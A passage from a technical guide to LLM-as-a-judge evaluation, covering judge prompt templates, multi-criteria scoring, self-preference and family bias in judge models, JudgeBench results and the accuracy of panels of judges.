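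The evidence that the questions are realistic is weaker. Two volunteers tried to distinguish 30 generated mathematics questions from 30 "real-life" ones, and nearly half the time they said they could not tell. But the "real-life" questions came from school competitions, college entrance exams and MT-Bench, so the test did not compare the generated questions with what users ask. Some generated questions also look easy. One asks for the three most significant historical events in a passage and their dates, but the passage mentions only three events and gives the date of each.

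Zhao and colleagues also checked whether models had an advantage on questions they had written themselves. GPT-4 Turbo won 80% of its mathematics debates against Claude 3 Haiku when it wrote the questions, and 77% when Haiku wrote them. Because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger, this result provides little evidence about closely matched models, where a few points could decide which ranks higher.

Generated questions are easier to adapt than hand-written ones. For a Chinese version of Auto-Arena, Zhao and colleagues only had to translate the prompts. Seven of the models ranked also had Chinese-language votes on Chatbot Arena, and the two rankings of those seven differed only by two swaps of neighbouring models. In the main experiment, the whole procedure cost about $5 per model. But only the wording of the questions is new. Their eight categories are the same as MT-Bench's, and the samples shown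 to the examiner include MT-Bench's Hawaii blog post, so Auto-Arena keeps much of MT-Bench's choice of what to test.

### Sets in use in 2026

Arena-Hard v2.0 is still in use. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (October 2026), a study of how a judge's instructions affect its verdicts, used 500 prompts from it. The first version is also still available in EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, with its original baseline and judge, both GPT-4 models from 2023. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results for 72 models, but the top two are o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

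AlpacaEval is still available as a software package, with GPT-4 Turbo as its default baseline. That model is so far behind the leading models of 2026 that most of them would probably score close to 100%. Researchers still use MT-Bench to study judges, as in Tripathi and colleagues' 2025 experiment with rewritten answers. Artificial Analysis includes none of the three sets in its current index.

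## Writing the judge's prompt, and what a fixed template constrains

After choosing the questions, a team writes the template, whose wording usually has to serve every question in the set.

### The parts of the MT-Bench template

The default template that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench contains about 150 words of instructions, followed by the question and the two answers.

The prompt begins by telling the model to "act as an impartial judge". Without that role, a model that reads a question might answer it instead of judging the answers. The next sentence sets the overall standard, which is to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better.

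The template then lists "factors such as" helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, so the judge may consider others too. It doesn't define these qualities or weight them. The human raters in the study had to interpret the same vague list, since they read almost the same instructions, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly.

Next, the judge must compare the answers and write a short explanation before giving a verdict. The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. People can also check the explanation for mistakes, but it may not give the real reason for the verdict. When GPT-4 judged the same two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, it called whichever came first "more detailed".

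The prompt then includes three warnings against favouring an answer because of its position, its length or the assistant's name. They add only about 40 words, but a judge might not follow them.

Finally, the template fixes the output format. The judge must end with A, B, or C for a tie. The brackets help software find the verdict, since the letters A and B also appear throughout the explanation. Vicuna-13B, used as a judge without further training, broke the format in 22.5% of comparisons. It often wrote a sentence such as "Answer A is better than answer B", which a simple program can't parse. Zheng and colleagues then trained a version that chose directly among three labels, and the format errors disappeared.

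Verdicts that software can't read can distort a win rate. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek-R1-32B as a judge. Across five setups, their software failed to extract the judge's ratings in 8% to 40% of cases and recorded "no preference" instead. Suppose a candidate wins 80% of the readable verdicts, but a fifth of all verdicts are unreadable. If each unreadable verdict counts as a tie, worth half a win, the win rate falls to 74%.

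### The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto templates

AlpacaEval 2.0 requires much less of the judge, which names the better output without explaining why. The software then reads the probability that the judge gave to each of the two possible names. *alpaca eval*, the software package from tatsu-lab, the Stanford group behind the test, lists this "weighted" method with GPT-4 Turbo as its default.

Reading the probability preserves information that is lost when only the judge's chosen letter is recorded. If the judge prefers the candidate with a probability of 0.55 on every question, AlpacaEval reports a win rate of 55%, whereas counting only the winners would give 100%. However, the probability measures the judge's confidence, not the size of the difference, so an answer that the judge is 95% sure is slightly better gets almost a full win. The method also produces no explanation to check, and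 it needs a judge whose provider reveals the probabilities.

In Arena-Hard-Auto, according to Li and colleagues, the judge first writes its own answer to the question, then rates its preference on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one candidate's answer to a strong preference for the other's. Feuer and colleagues write that the ranking software counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. A candidate that narrowly wins two comparisons and badly loses a third therefore has two points for it and three against.

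A judge may copy errors from the two answers it is comparing even when it is told to write its own answer first, which should make it less dependent on them. GPT-4 often did so when Zheng and colleagues gave it a similar instruction for mathematics questions. One problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Assistant A correctly gave 19 (the integers from −14 to 4), while Assistant B worked through the problem and miscounted them as 20. GPT-4 reproduced B's working, including the error, and declared B the winner, although it answered 19 when given the question separately.

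| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge writes before its verdict | A short comparison | Nothing | Its own answer to the question |
| Form of the verdict | A, B or tie | A probability for each answer | One of five degrees of preference |
| Effect of a large difference in quality | None | Only through the judge's confidence | A strong preference counts three times |

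### Questions with two turns

Each second question in MT-Bench refers back to the first, so a judge comparing two models has to keep track of four answers. Zheng and colleagues first tried judging the two turns in separate prompts, but the judge made a mistake that showed a problem with separating them.

The user had asked for five ideas for turning famous artworks into interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan for the second idea, with a budget. Assistant A planned its second idea, which was based on Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*. Assistant B's plan was for the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 took "the second example" to mean B's *Mona Lisa* idea for both assistants, decided A had planned the wrong artwork, and chose B.

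The revised template shows both conversations in full. Assistant A's two questions and answers come first, between markers for the beginning and end of the conversation, and Assistant B's follow in the same form. Zheng and colleagues report that this greatly reduced such mix-ups.

The paper also says that the judge is asked to focus on the second question, but the printed pairwise template doesn't include that request, although the two-turn template for grading single answers does. A team that copies the pairwise template may therefore get verdicts that depend partly on the first turn.

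### How wording changes the results

Zheng and colleagues tested their wording by having GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions twice. Judges then compared the two answers in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders. The test was deliberately hard, since two answers from one model are often about equally good.

The researchers compared the default template with three variants. "Rename" changed the assistants' names. In "Score", the judge scored each answer instead of picking a winner. "Short" left out instructions such as the warning about position and the request for an explanation.

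| Template | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 65.0% | 46.2% | 23.8% |
| Rename | 66.2% | 51.2% | 56.2% |
| Score | 51.2% | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Short | 62.5% | 38.8% | 22.5% |

With 80 pairs, each pair is worth 1.25 percentage points. When the warning and the explanation were removed, GPT-4's result fell by two pairs and Claude-v1's by one, which could easily be chance. GPT-3.5's fell by six. These instructions seem to have helped two of the three judges little, although the test can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the explanation.

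Changing the assistants' names had the largest effect. Claude-v1's consistency more than doubled under "rename", because it had been favouring the answer labelled "Assistant A" even though the template told it not to favour certain names. Asking for scores made GPT-4 consistent on 11 fewer pairs and GPT-3.5 on seven more, so a wording that makes one judge more consistent can make another less so.

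Adding examples improved GPT-4's consistency more than any of these changes did. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to the template, one for each possible verdict, its consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. The longer prompt cost four times as much, and GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same. A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, since one that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent.

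Those judges date from 2023. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, with three levels of prompt detail. The shortest prompt gave only the basic task, and the longest added detailed instructions, a step-by-step procedure and several examples. The judges graded single answers rather than pairs.

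In one task, the judges received 600 hard exam questions, each with the correct solution and an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and marked each answer correct or incorrect. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and more detail in the prompt rarely changed it. Detailed prompts did make the judges stricter, and the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points.

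A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600, so a shift of 28.9 points changes the direction of only about six of them. But two features of the test may have made prompts look less important than they are. The judges could see the correct solution. And whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as the truth, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

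Prompt detail mattered more when the task was subjective. When the judges rated how toxic sentences were, the longest prompt reduced their average bias relative to human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Detail made almost no difference when they rated how positive or negative a sentence was, a task on which people agreed more with one another. Choosing the better of two essays is also subjective, so wording may matter there too.

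The scale can also affect ratings. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, after conversion to the 1–7 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and toxic. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that changing the rubric and scale improves a benchmark more cheaply than adding questions or judges, but that researchers almost never vary them.

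Adding instructions to a prompt can make the results worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) studied prompts for carrying out tasks, not for judging. In one test, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from supplied documents and had to cite them properly. It passed 26 of 30 cases with the original prompt, but only 9 of 30 after Commey added a set of general rules. Stricter instructions about output format did help both of the models tested to extract information. Changes to a judge's template could also make it worse, so it makes sense to rerun a set of comparisons with known human verdicts after every change, even one that looks harmless.

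### One list of criteria for every question

The six qualities in the MT-Bench template suit some questions much better than others. Creativity is important in a poem but usually irrelevant to a proof, where one false step can make a detailed and elegant argument worthless. The template mentions neither safety nor urgency, though an answer to a medical question needs to say when the symptoms are an emergency. A judge can give accuracy more weight in a proof than in a poem without being told to, but the template doesn't specify how much more.

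Zheng and colleagues replace the six qualities with correctness and helpfulness in their solve-first template for mathematics and reasoning questions and in the version with a reference solution. They acknowledge that, for the other questions, their study combines separate qualities into a single measure, and they suggest that a fuller evaluation would separate them.

A single verdict causes trouble when the qualities conflict. Suppose a teacher asks for a short poem explaining to children why the Moon has phases. Answer A explains correctly that the Sun always lights half of the Moon and that we see different amounts of the lit half during the month, but its verse is flat. Answer B is lively and full of images, but says that the Earth's shadow causes the phases. (The shadow causes lunar eclipses.) A judge might rate the two answers like this, with positive numbers favouring A:

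| Quality | Rating, from −2 to +2 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | +2 |
| Creativity | −2 |
| Level of detail | −1 |
| Helpfulness, relevance and depth | 0 each |

If every quality counts equally, the total is −1 and B wins, but counting accuracy double makes the total +1 and A wins. The template gives no weights, so both verdicts are consistent with its instructions. The teacher would probably want A, while someone choosing a poem for a magazine might prefer B and correct the science.

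A win rate combines many verdicts into one number, so it doesn't show when a model is better on one criterion and worse on another. If one model usually wins on accuracy and loses on creativity, and another does the reverse, both can score 50% against the same baseline. A school and a magazine would want different models, but they couldn't use the win rate to choose between them.

### Whether judges follow the stated criteria

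One remedy is to make the judge rate each quality separately before giving an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tested this with Arena-Hard-Auto's questions and a new template with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compares the two answers on each criterion, considers how much each criterion should count for that question, and then gives its verdict on a five-point scale.

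If the judge bases its verdict on the criteria, its five ratings should largely predict the verdict. Feuer and colleagues checked this with a regression, which finds the weights that predict the verdicts best:

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

A more flexible version, in which criteria could interact and have nonlinear effects, explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variation. It left the following shares unexplained.

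| Judge | Variation in verdicts not explained by the judge's own ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

The ratings also differed little across criteria. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so an answer rated highly on correctness was nearly always rated highly on style and safety too. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges were measuring something close to one general impression. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly warns that judges often confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

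The figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The regression uses one set of weights for all questions, but the template requires the judge to choose weights to suit each question. A judge that gave more weight to correctness for code and to style for poems would be following its instructions, yet the regression would leave some of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. DeepSeek-R1-32B's many unreadable ratings may also account for some of its poor result.

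The high correlations come from a group of models that included OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and a version of Llama 3 with no training as an assistant. The baseline was GPT-4. Answers from such weak models probably lose to GPT-4's on every criterion, so scores on the different criteria would correlate even if the judge assessed each one properly. Closely matched models would be a better test.

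The template also links the criteria. It instructs the judge not to mix them, but it includes the sentence "Short answers typically score higher on correctness" and a matching sentence about conciseness. A judge that applied both sentences would give similar ratings for correctness and conciseness.

Even so, all the judges used the same template, and their ratings predicted their verdicts to very different degrees. A list of criteria in a prompt is therefore poor evidence of what a particular judge measures. The experiment by Tripathi and colleagues with formatting instructions supports this, since the judges usually picked a winner even though both answers met the only criterion that was supposed to count. Feuer and colleagues' judges are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, which may follow such lists better, but a team can easily repeat the regression on its own judge.

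### Alternatives to one fixed list

A template can settle conflicts between criteria by ranking them. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in prompts that ask a language model to describe pairs of answers for training a model. The dataset already records which answer is better, and the language model names the most important difference between the two. If there are several differences, it must choose the first that applies from a fixed order: safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, reasoning, helpfulness and style. To depend less on any one wording, *SP2DPO* uses three versions of the prompt with each of three models, which gives nine descriptions of each pair.

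In a judge's template, this order would make answer A win the comparison of Moon poems. But a strict order can give small errors too much weight. A wrong date in the last line would outweigh any difference in writing quality, even if readers don't care about the poem's dates.

A team can also report a separate win rate for each criterion. The school could then look at accuracy and the magazine at creativity. Judging five criteria in separate prompts costs about five times as much as judging them all in one. When Feuer and colleagues compared the two methods, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Separate prompts may therefore add little if a team only wants a ranking.

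WildBench, a 2024 test made from real users' requests, gives the judge a checklist of requirements specific to each task, rather than general qualities to look for. A checklist for the Moon poem might include whether the poem explains the phases correctly, whether a child could understand it and whether it avoids attributing them to the Earth's shadow. The judge still compares two answers, but it uses the checklist to do so.

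Yes-or-no questions also make a judge easier to check. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) splits legal requirements for AI systems into such questions. One is whether a response presents claims as coming from a human or a named human expert. The paper compares the judge's answers with the expected ones on 49 prepared cases covering five requirements, so developers can see which questions the judge gets wrong. It also points out that a judge could be perfectly reliable and still be useless if it marked every response as compliant.

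A judge that follows a checklist closely may ignore a strength or an error that the checklist's writer didn't anticipate. Writing 500 good checklists is also much more work than writing one template. A language model can draft them, but then that model's standards for a good answer shape the results. The study of divided rubrics described earlier also found that more detail doesn't guarantee better agreement.

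Separate templates for different kinds of work are a compromise. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* offers judge templates for text, multi-turn conversations and other uses, with versions for single answers and for pairs. A team could also use one template for code, another for medical advice and a third for fiction. The criteria would fit the questions better, and a subject expert could review each template. But an overall win rate would average verdicts based on three different standards, so reporting the three results separately would be clearer.

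The most flexible option is to let the judge write its own criteria for each comparison. This suits unusual questions that a fixed template doesn't cover, but it can treat candidates unequally. The judge might stress brevity when it compares one candidate with the baseline and thoroughness when it compares the next, or change its criteria to favor one answer after reading both. A team can reduce this problem by having a model write a checklist for each question before it sees any answers, then using that checklist for every candidate. This approach has the same strengths and weaknesses as other checklists.

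Candidates' win rates can still be compared with one another under question-specific criteria if the judge uses the same checklist and the same baseline for every candidate's answer to, say, question 12. The main drawback is that the new win rates can't be compared with results from the old template. If a win rate rises from 55% to 60%, nobody can tell whether the model improved or the new wording produced the change.

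A team can fix this by judging the older answers again under the new template, without generating them again if it has saved them. At Arena-Hard-Auto's 2024 price of about $20 per candidate, judging 20 models again would cost about $400. That is cheap for a team with its own leaderboard, but someone who compares their model with published scores may not have the other models' answers to judge again.

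A template that stays the same for years is also easy to exploit. Answers with no real content have scored well under published templates, and Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* notes that a "null model" entry ranks at the top of AlpacaEval's leaderboard data.

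## Choosing the judge model

A good judge model picks the better of two answers, and its verdict doesn't depend on which model wrote them. Some models do well on the first requirement but badly on the second, so a team needs evidence on both.

### Competence

In the mathematics test described earlier, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when the template included a solution it had produced separately. It could solve many such problems itself, but the answers it was judging misled it.

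In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. As the judge, GPT-4 correctly calculated subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged B correct. When given the question without the two answers, it answered $280.

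Having $295 in the prompt probably made the judge more likely to repeat that number, even though the sum was simple. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on a logic question, which asked whether bananas cost more than both apples and oranges if oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. Both assistants said this conclusion was false, and GPT-4 praised both answers as accurate, although it answered correctly when asked the question separately.

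A separate solution helps because the judge writes it before seeing any wrong answers, but the judge must be able to solve the problem. If it can't, a wrong solution may become the reference in the template, and a correct answer may lose.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can recognise correct answers. It uses hard questions with known answers, taken from university-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, answered each question several times, and software checked the results. Tan and colleagues kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer to each with a wrong one. They also had a second model check the marking, and dropped answers that the software had failed only because of their format.

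The finished test has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge can't identify the correct one by recognising a better model's style.

The judge sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. It gets a point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 56.57% with the Arena-Hard template.

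Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance, which is correct for a judge that consistently chooses by some irrelevant feature. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. GPT-4o therefore scored well above the coin-tossing judge, but only slightly above the consistent one.

| Judge | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked only for a verdict | 50.9% |
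| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard template | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard template | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 80.9% |

The best scores came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that works through a problem before answering. Changing only the reasoning setting shifted its scores by about ten points.

Several later results are also around 80%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained a judge that scored 82.0%. Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 64.6% to 78.6% without any training. Morandi prompted the model to explain the topic to a beginner, find gaps in its explanation and then decide. The model did this ten times, then reviewed all ten attempts in an eleventh call to reach a final verdict. The new prompt accounted for 9.4 of the 14 points gained,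 a majority vote over the ten attempts for 3.7, and the final review for 0.9, or about three pairs.

Small differences between these results mean little, because the scoring methods differ. Morandi scored one final verdict per pair, which is an easier test than requiring the right verdict in both orders. The comparison table in Wang, Liu and colleagues' paper averages over pairs for some judges and over the four subjects for others. It lists GRAM-R² at 81.0%, but weighting its subject scores by the number of pairs gives about 84.9%, which is higher than the 82.0% for their own judge. These results are also a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger than any in the table above.

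Judging these pairs was about as hard as solving the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. The two scores were further apart in some subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, and GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics (75.0%) than at solving it (58.9%). A team with an answer key for some of its questions can therefore learn something about a possible judge by having it answer them, but for code it should test the judging as well.

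Models were particularly bad at spotting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score dropped to 44.8%, from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs, while GPT-4o's dropped only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Favouritism can't explain Claude's result, because Claude had written both answers in every pair. A more likely reason is that whatever leads Claude to make an error also leads it to accept that error when judging.

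Extra reasoning costs money, but it can improve accuracy more than a longer prompt does and cost less. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Turning on their reasoning mode gave the highest accuracy for less than twice the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt took more than eight times the computation and improved accuracy less.

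### What kind of mistakes a judge makes

Two judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared possible judges' rubric grades with those of legal experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with the experts slightly more than GPT-5.4, with a kappa of 0.726 against 0.715. But it wrongly failed items about three times as often as it wrongly passed them, while GPT-5.4's mistakes were more evenly divided. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 because an answer has to pass every item. If a strict judge wrongly fails 5% of good items, a perfect answer to a ten-item rubric passes only about 60% of the time.

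A judge's strictness matters less in pairwise comparison if it is equally strict with both answers, but often it is stricter with one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had four models decide whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted failed conversations by a Claude agent 17 to 23 percentage points more often than failed conversations by a GPT-4o agent on the same tasks. GPT-6 Sol was instead stricter with the Claude agent and much more likely to reject its successes.

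These mistakes changed the comparison between the agents. On airline tasks, the reference results put GPT-4o 2.1 points behind the Claude agent, which could easily be chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the gap was 12.2 points and statistically significant. Judges from Google and OpenAI erred in the same direction, so the cause may be that the stronger agent's failures looked more like successes, rather than that one Claude model favoured another.

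### Self-preference or better answers?

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better. If GPT-4 picks its own answer over LLaMA-13B's nearly every time, those choices may nearly all be correct. Evidence of self-preference has to show that a judge picks its own answers more often than their quality justifies.

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. The researchers concluded that these gaps didn't establish whether judges favour their own answers, because the judges also rated some other models more highly than people did, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data. A judge that scores detailed lists higher than people do will overrate every model that writes them, including itself. A controlled test would have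 to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made a more direct case in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that a model's preference for its own summaries of news articles was correlated with its ability to recognise its own text, which suggested that the judge was responding to authorship.

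Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated this experiment and three others with an additional control. They looked at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than its opponent's, according to an answer key or to other models. Choosing that answer is a mistake, but the judge might make the same mistake about anyone's answer if the question is hard. So they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent, and measured the difference:

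self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

For example, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own worse answers to AlpacaEval questions with an average probability of 37.6%, and other models' worse answers with a probability of 32.7%. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 4.9 points of self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference remained after this kind of subtraction.

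On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed. GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles with a probability of 49.2%, but other models' worse summaries with a probability of about 67%. This part of the test had only 59 summaries for GPT-4 and used GPT-5 to judge which summaries were worse. In some larger models, self-preference remained after the control. On MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points.

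### The study of 20 models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

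Each model then judged its own answers against equally good answers from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Yang, Hu and colleagues counted how often the model picked its own answer in both orders. From this they subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge picked a preselected answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a self-preference close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points.

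A judge can get a result near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B picked the preselected answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on position. To exclude such judges, Yang, Hu and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs of answers that differed greatly in quality. Thirteen models identified the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B) fell in between. Neither a model's ability to write good answers nor its ability to recognise them predicted how fair it was.

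The baseline does not rule out every explanation other than self-preference. Suppose a judge likes long answers and also writes them. It will often pick its own, but in pairs by other models the preselected answer will be the longer one only about half the time. Subtracting the baseline would then indicate self-preference even if the judge likes anyone's long answers just as much. The method also relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equal. In a check on 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, human experts agreed with the "equal" or "unequal" label for 79.8% of pairs.

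Yang, Hu and colleagues also tried to reduce self-preference in four of the models that favoured themselves. They had the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that won the most criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but more than half of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where it fell by 69.9%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

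### Newer evidence

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested. Eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked lowest overall, overrated their own.

Comparing judges on the same answer controls for answer quality much better than the 2023 comparison did. But a model that has learned something false about a drug might repeat the error in its answer and then mark that answer as correct, without favoring its own work as such. Whether the cause is a repeated error or self-preference matters for explaining the bias but makes little difference to a ranking, because the model's score is too high either way.

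In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written answers, so there was little style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told which model had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, even when the label was false. Hiding the models' names is therefore worthwhile, but an answer's style and the beliefs it expresses may still give the model that wrote it an advantage.

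A judge has less room to favor its own answers when there is a clear standard of correctness. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 504 of its own answers to 1,116 science questions as correct, and GPT-5.5 accepted 505 of the same answers. A judge's preferences have far more influence on open-ended questions.

### Judges and candidates from the same family

A judge may also favour models related to it, a bias called preference leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues studied it in a 2025 paper of that name, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes it. Developers often train a model on text that a stronger model has written. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's style, which a judge related to the stronger model may reward. The judge can be the same model that wrote the training data, one can be descended from the other, or they can belong to the same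 family.

Vicuna learned from ChatGPT conversations, and its judge, GPT-4, was also an OpenAI model. GPT-4 may therefore have overrated Vicuna, and a comparison with GPT-4 as the only judge couldn't rule this out. Picking a judge from a different company doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies seldom say which models wrote their training data.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found favouritism in 9 of 12 pairings between Qwen-based models. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, 9 or more would show favouritism about 7% of the time. *Legal Research Bench* reports no leniency towards models from the same provider, because each judge agreed with the experts least on those models. But leniency could also lower agreement,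 so this doesn't rule out favouritism.

If the judge and the baseline are the same model, as in AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge's preference for its own writing lowers every candidate's win rate. The ranking may not change if all candidates lose about the same amount, but those that write like the judge will probably lose less.

### One judge or a panel

A panel limits the influence of any single judge. If each of the three judges on Artificial Analysis' panel raised the win rate of models from its own family by 9 points, drawing one judge at random would reduce that advantage to 3 points. Some bias would remain, because models from other companies would get no such advantage.

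*K-Bench* (2026), a test based on real requests to scientific agents, used three judges, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for Claude Opus 5 were 1.8 points lower than those of the other two judges. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first, with an average lead of 0.42 points over Claude Opus 5. If a third of the scores came from GPT-5.6 Sol, its lower scores reduced Claude's average by about 0.6 points, which is more than that lead.

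GPT-5.6 Sol may be a strict judge of every model, including itself, in which case its marks would not have changed the order. Recalculating the results with only the two neutral judges would help settle this, but the K-Bench team postponed that check to the next version. A simpler rule is to exclude a judge from any comparison that involves a model from its own family.

Panels can also improve accuracy, provided their members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with this probability:

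0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judge models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right almost 90% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how independent the verdicts of real panels are. They asked the same model for several verdicts on each pair and calculated the correlation between its errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges notice which answer follows the instructions, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models.

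Their formula for correlated votes typically predicted the panels' accuracy on LLMBar to within about one percentage point, while the formula for independent votes was off by about eight. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula for correlated votes predicts that the panel of three judges, each 80% accurate, will be 80.5% accurate, a gain of half a point for three times the cost. Asking one model repeatedly is therefore a poor substitute for a better judge. Morandi's ten attempts had the same weakness, and on some questions all ten made the same mistake.

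Panels of different models did worse than they would have if their members had voted independently. Models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, and the judges in these panels shared a prompt. Before paying for a panel, a team can run the candidate models on a few hundred pairs with known answers and count how often they get the same pairs wrong.

### Smaller models trained to judge

A team can also train a small model specifically to judge. It is cheap to run, and if the team keeps the weights on its own computers, no provider can change or withdraw it.

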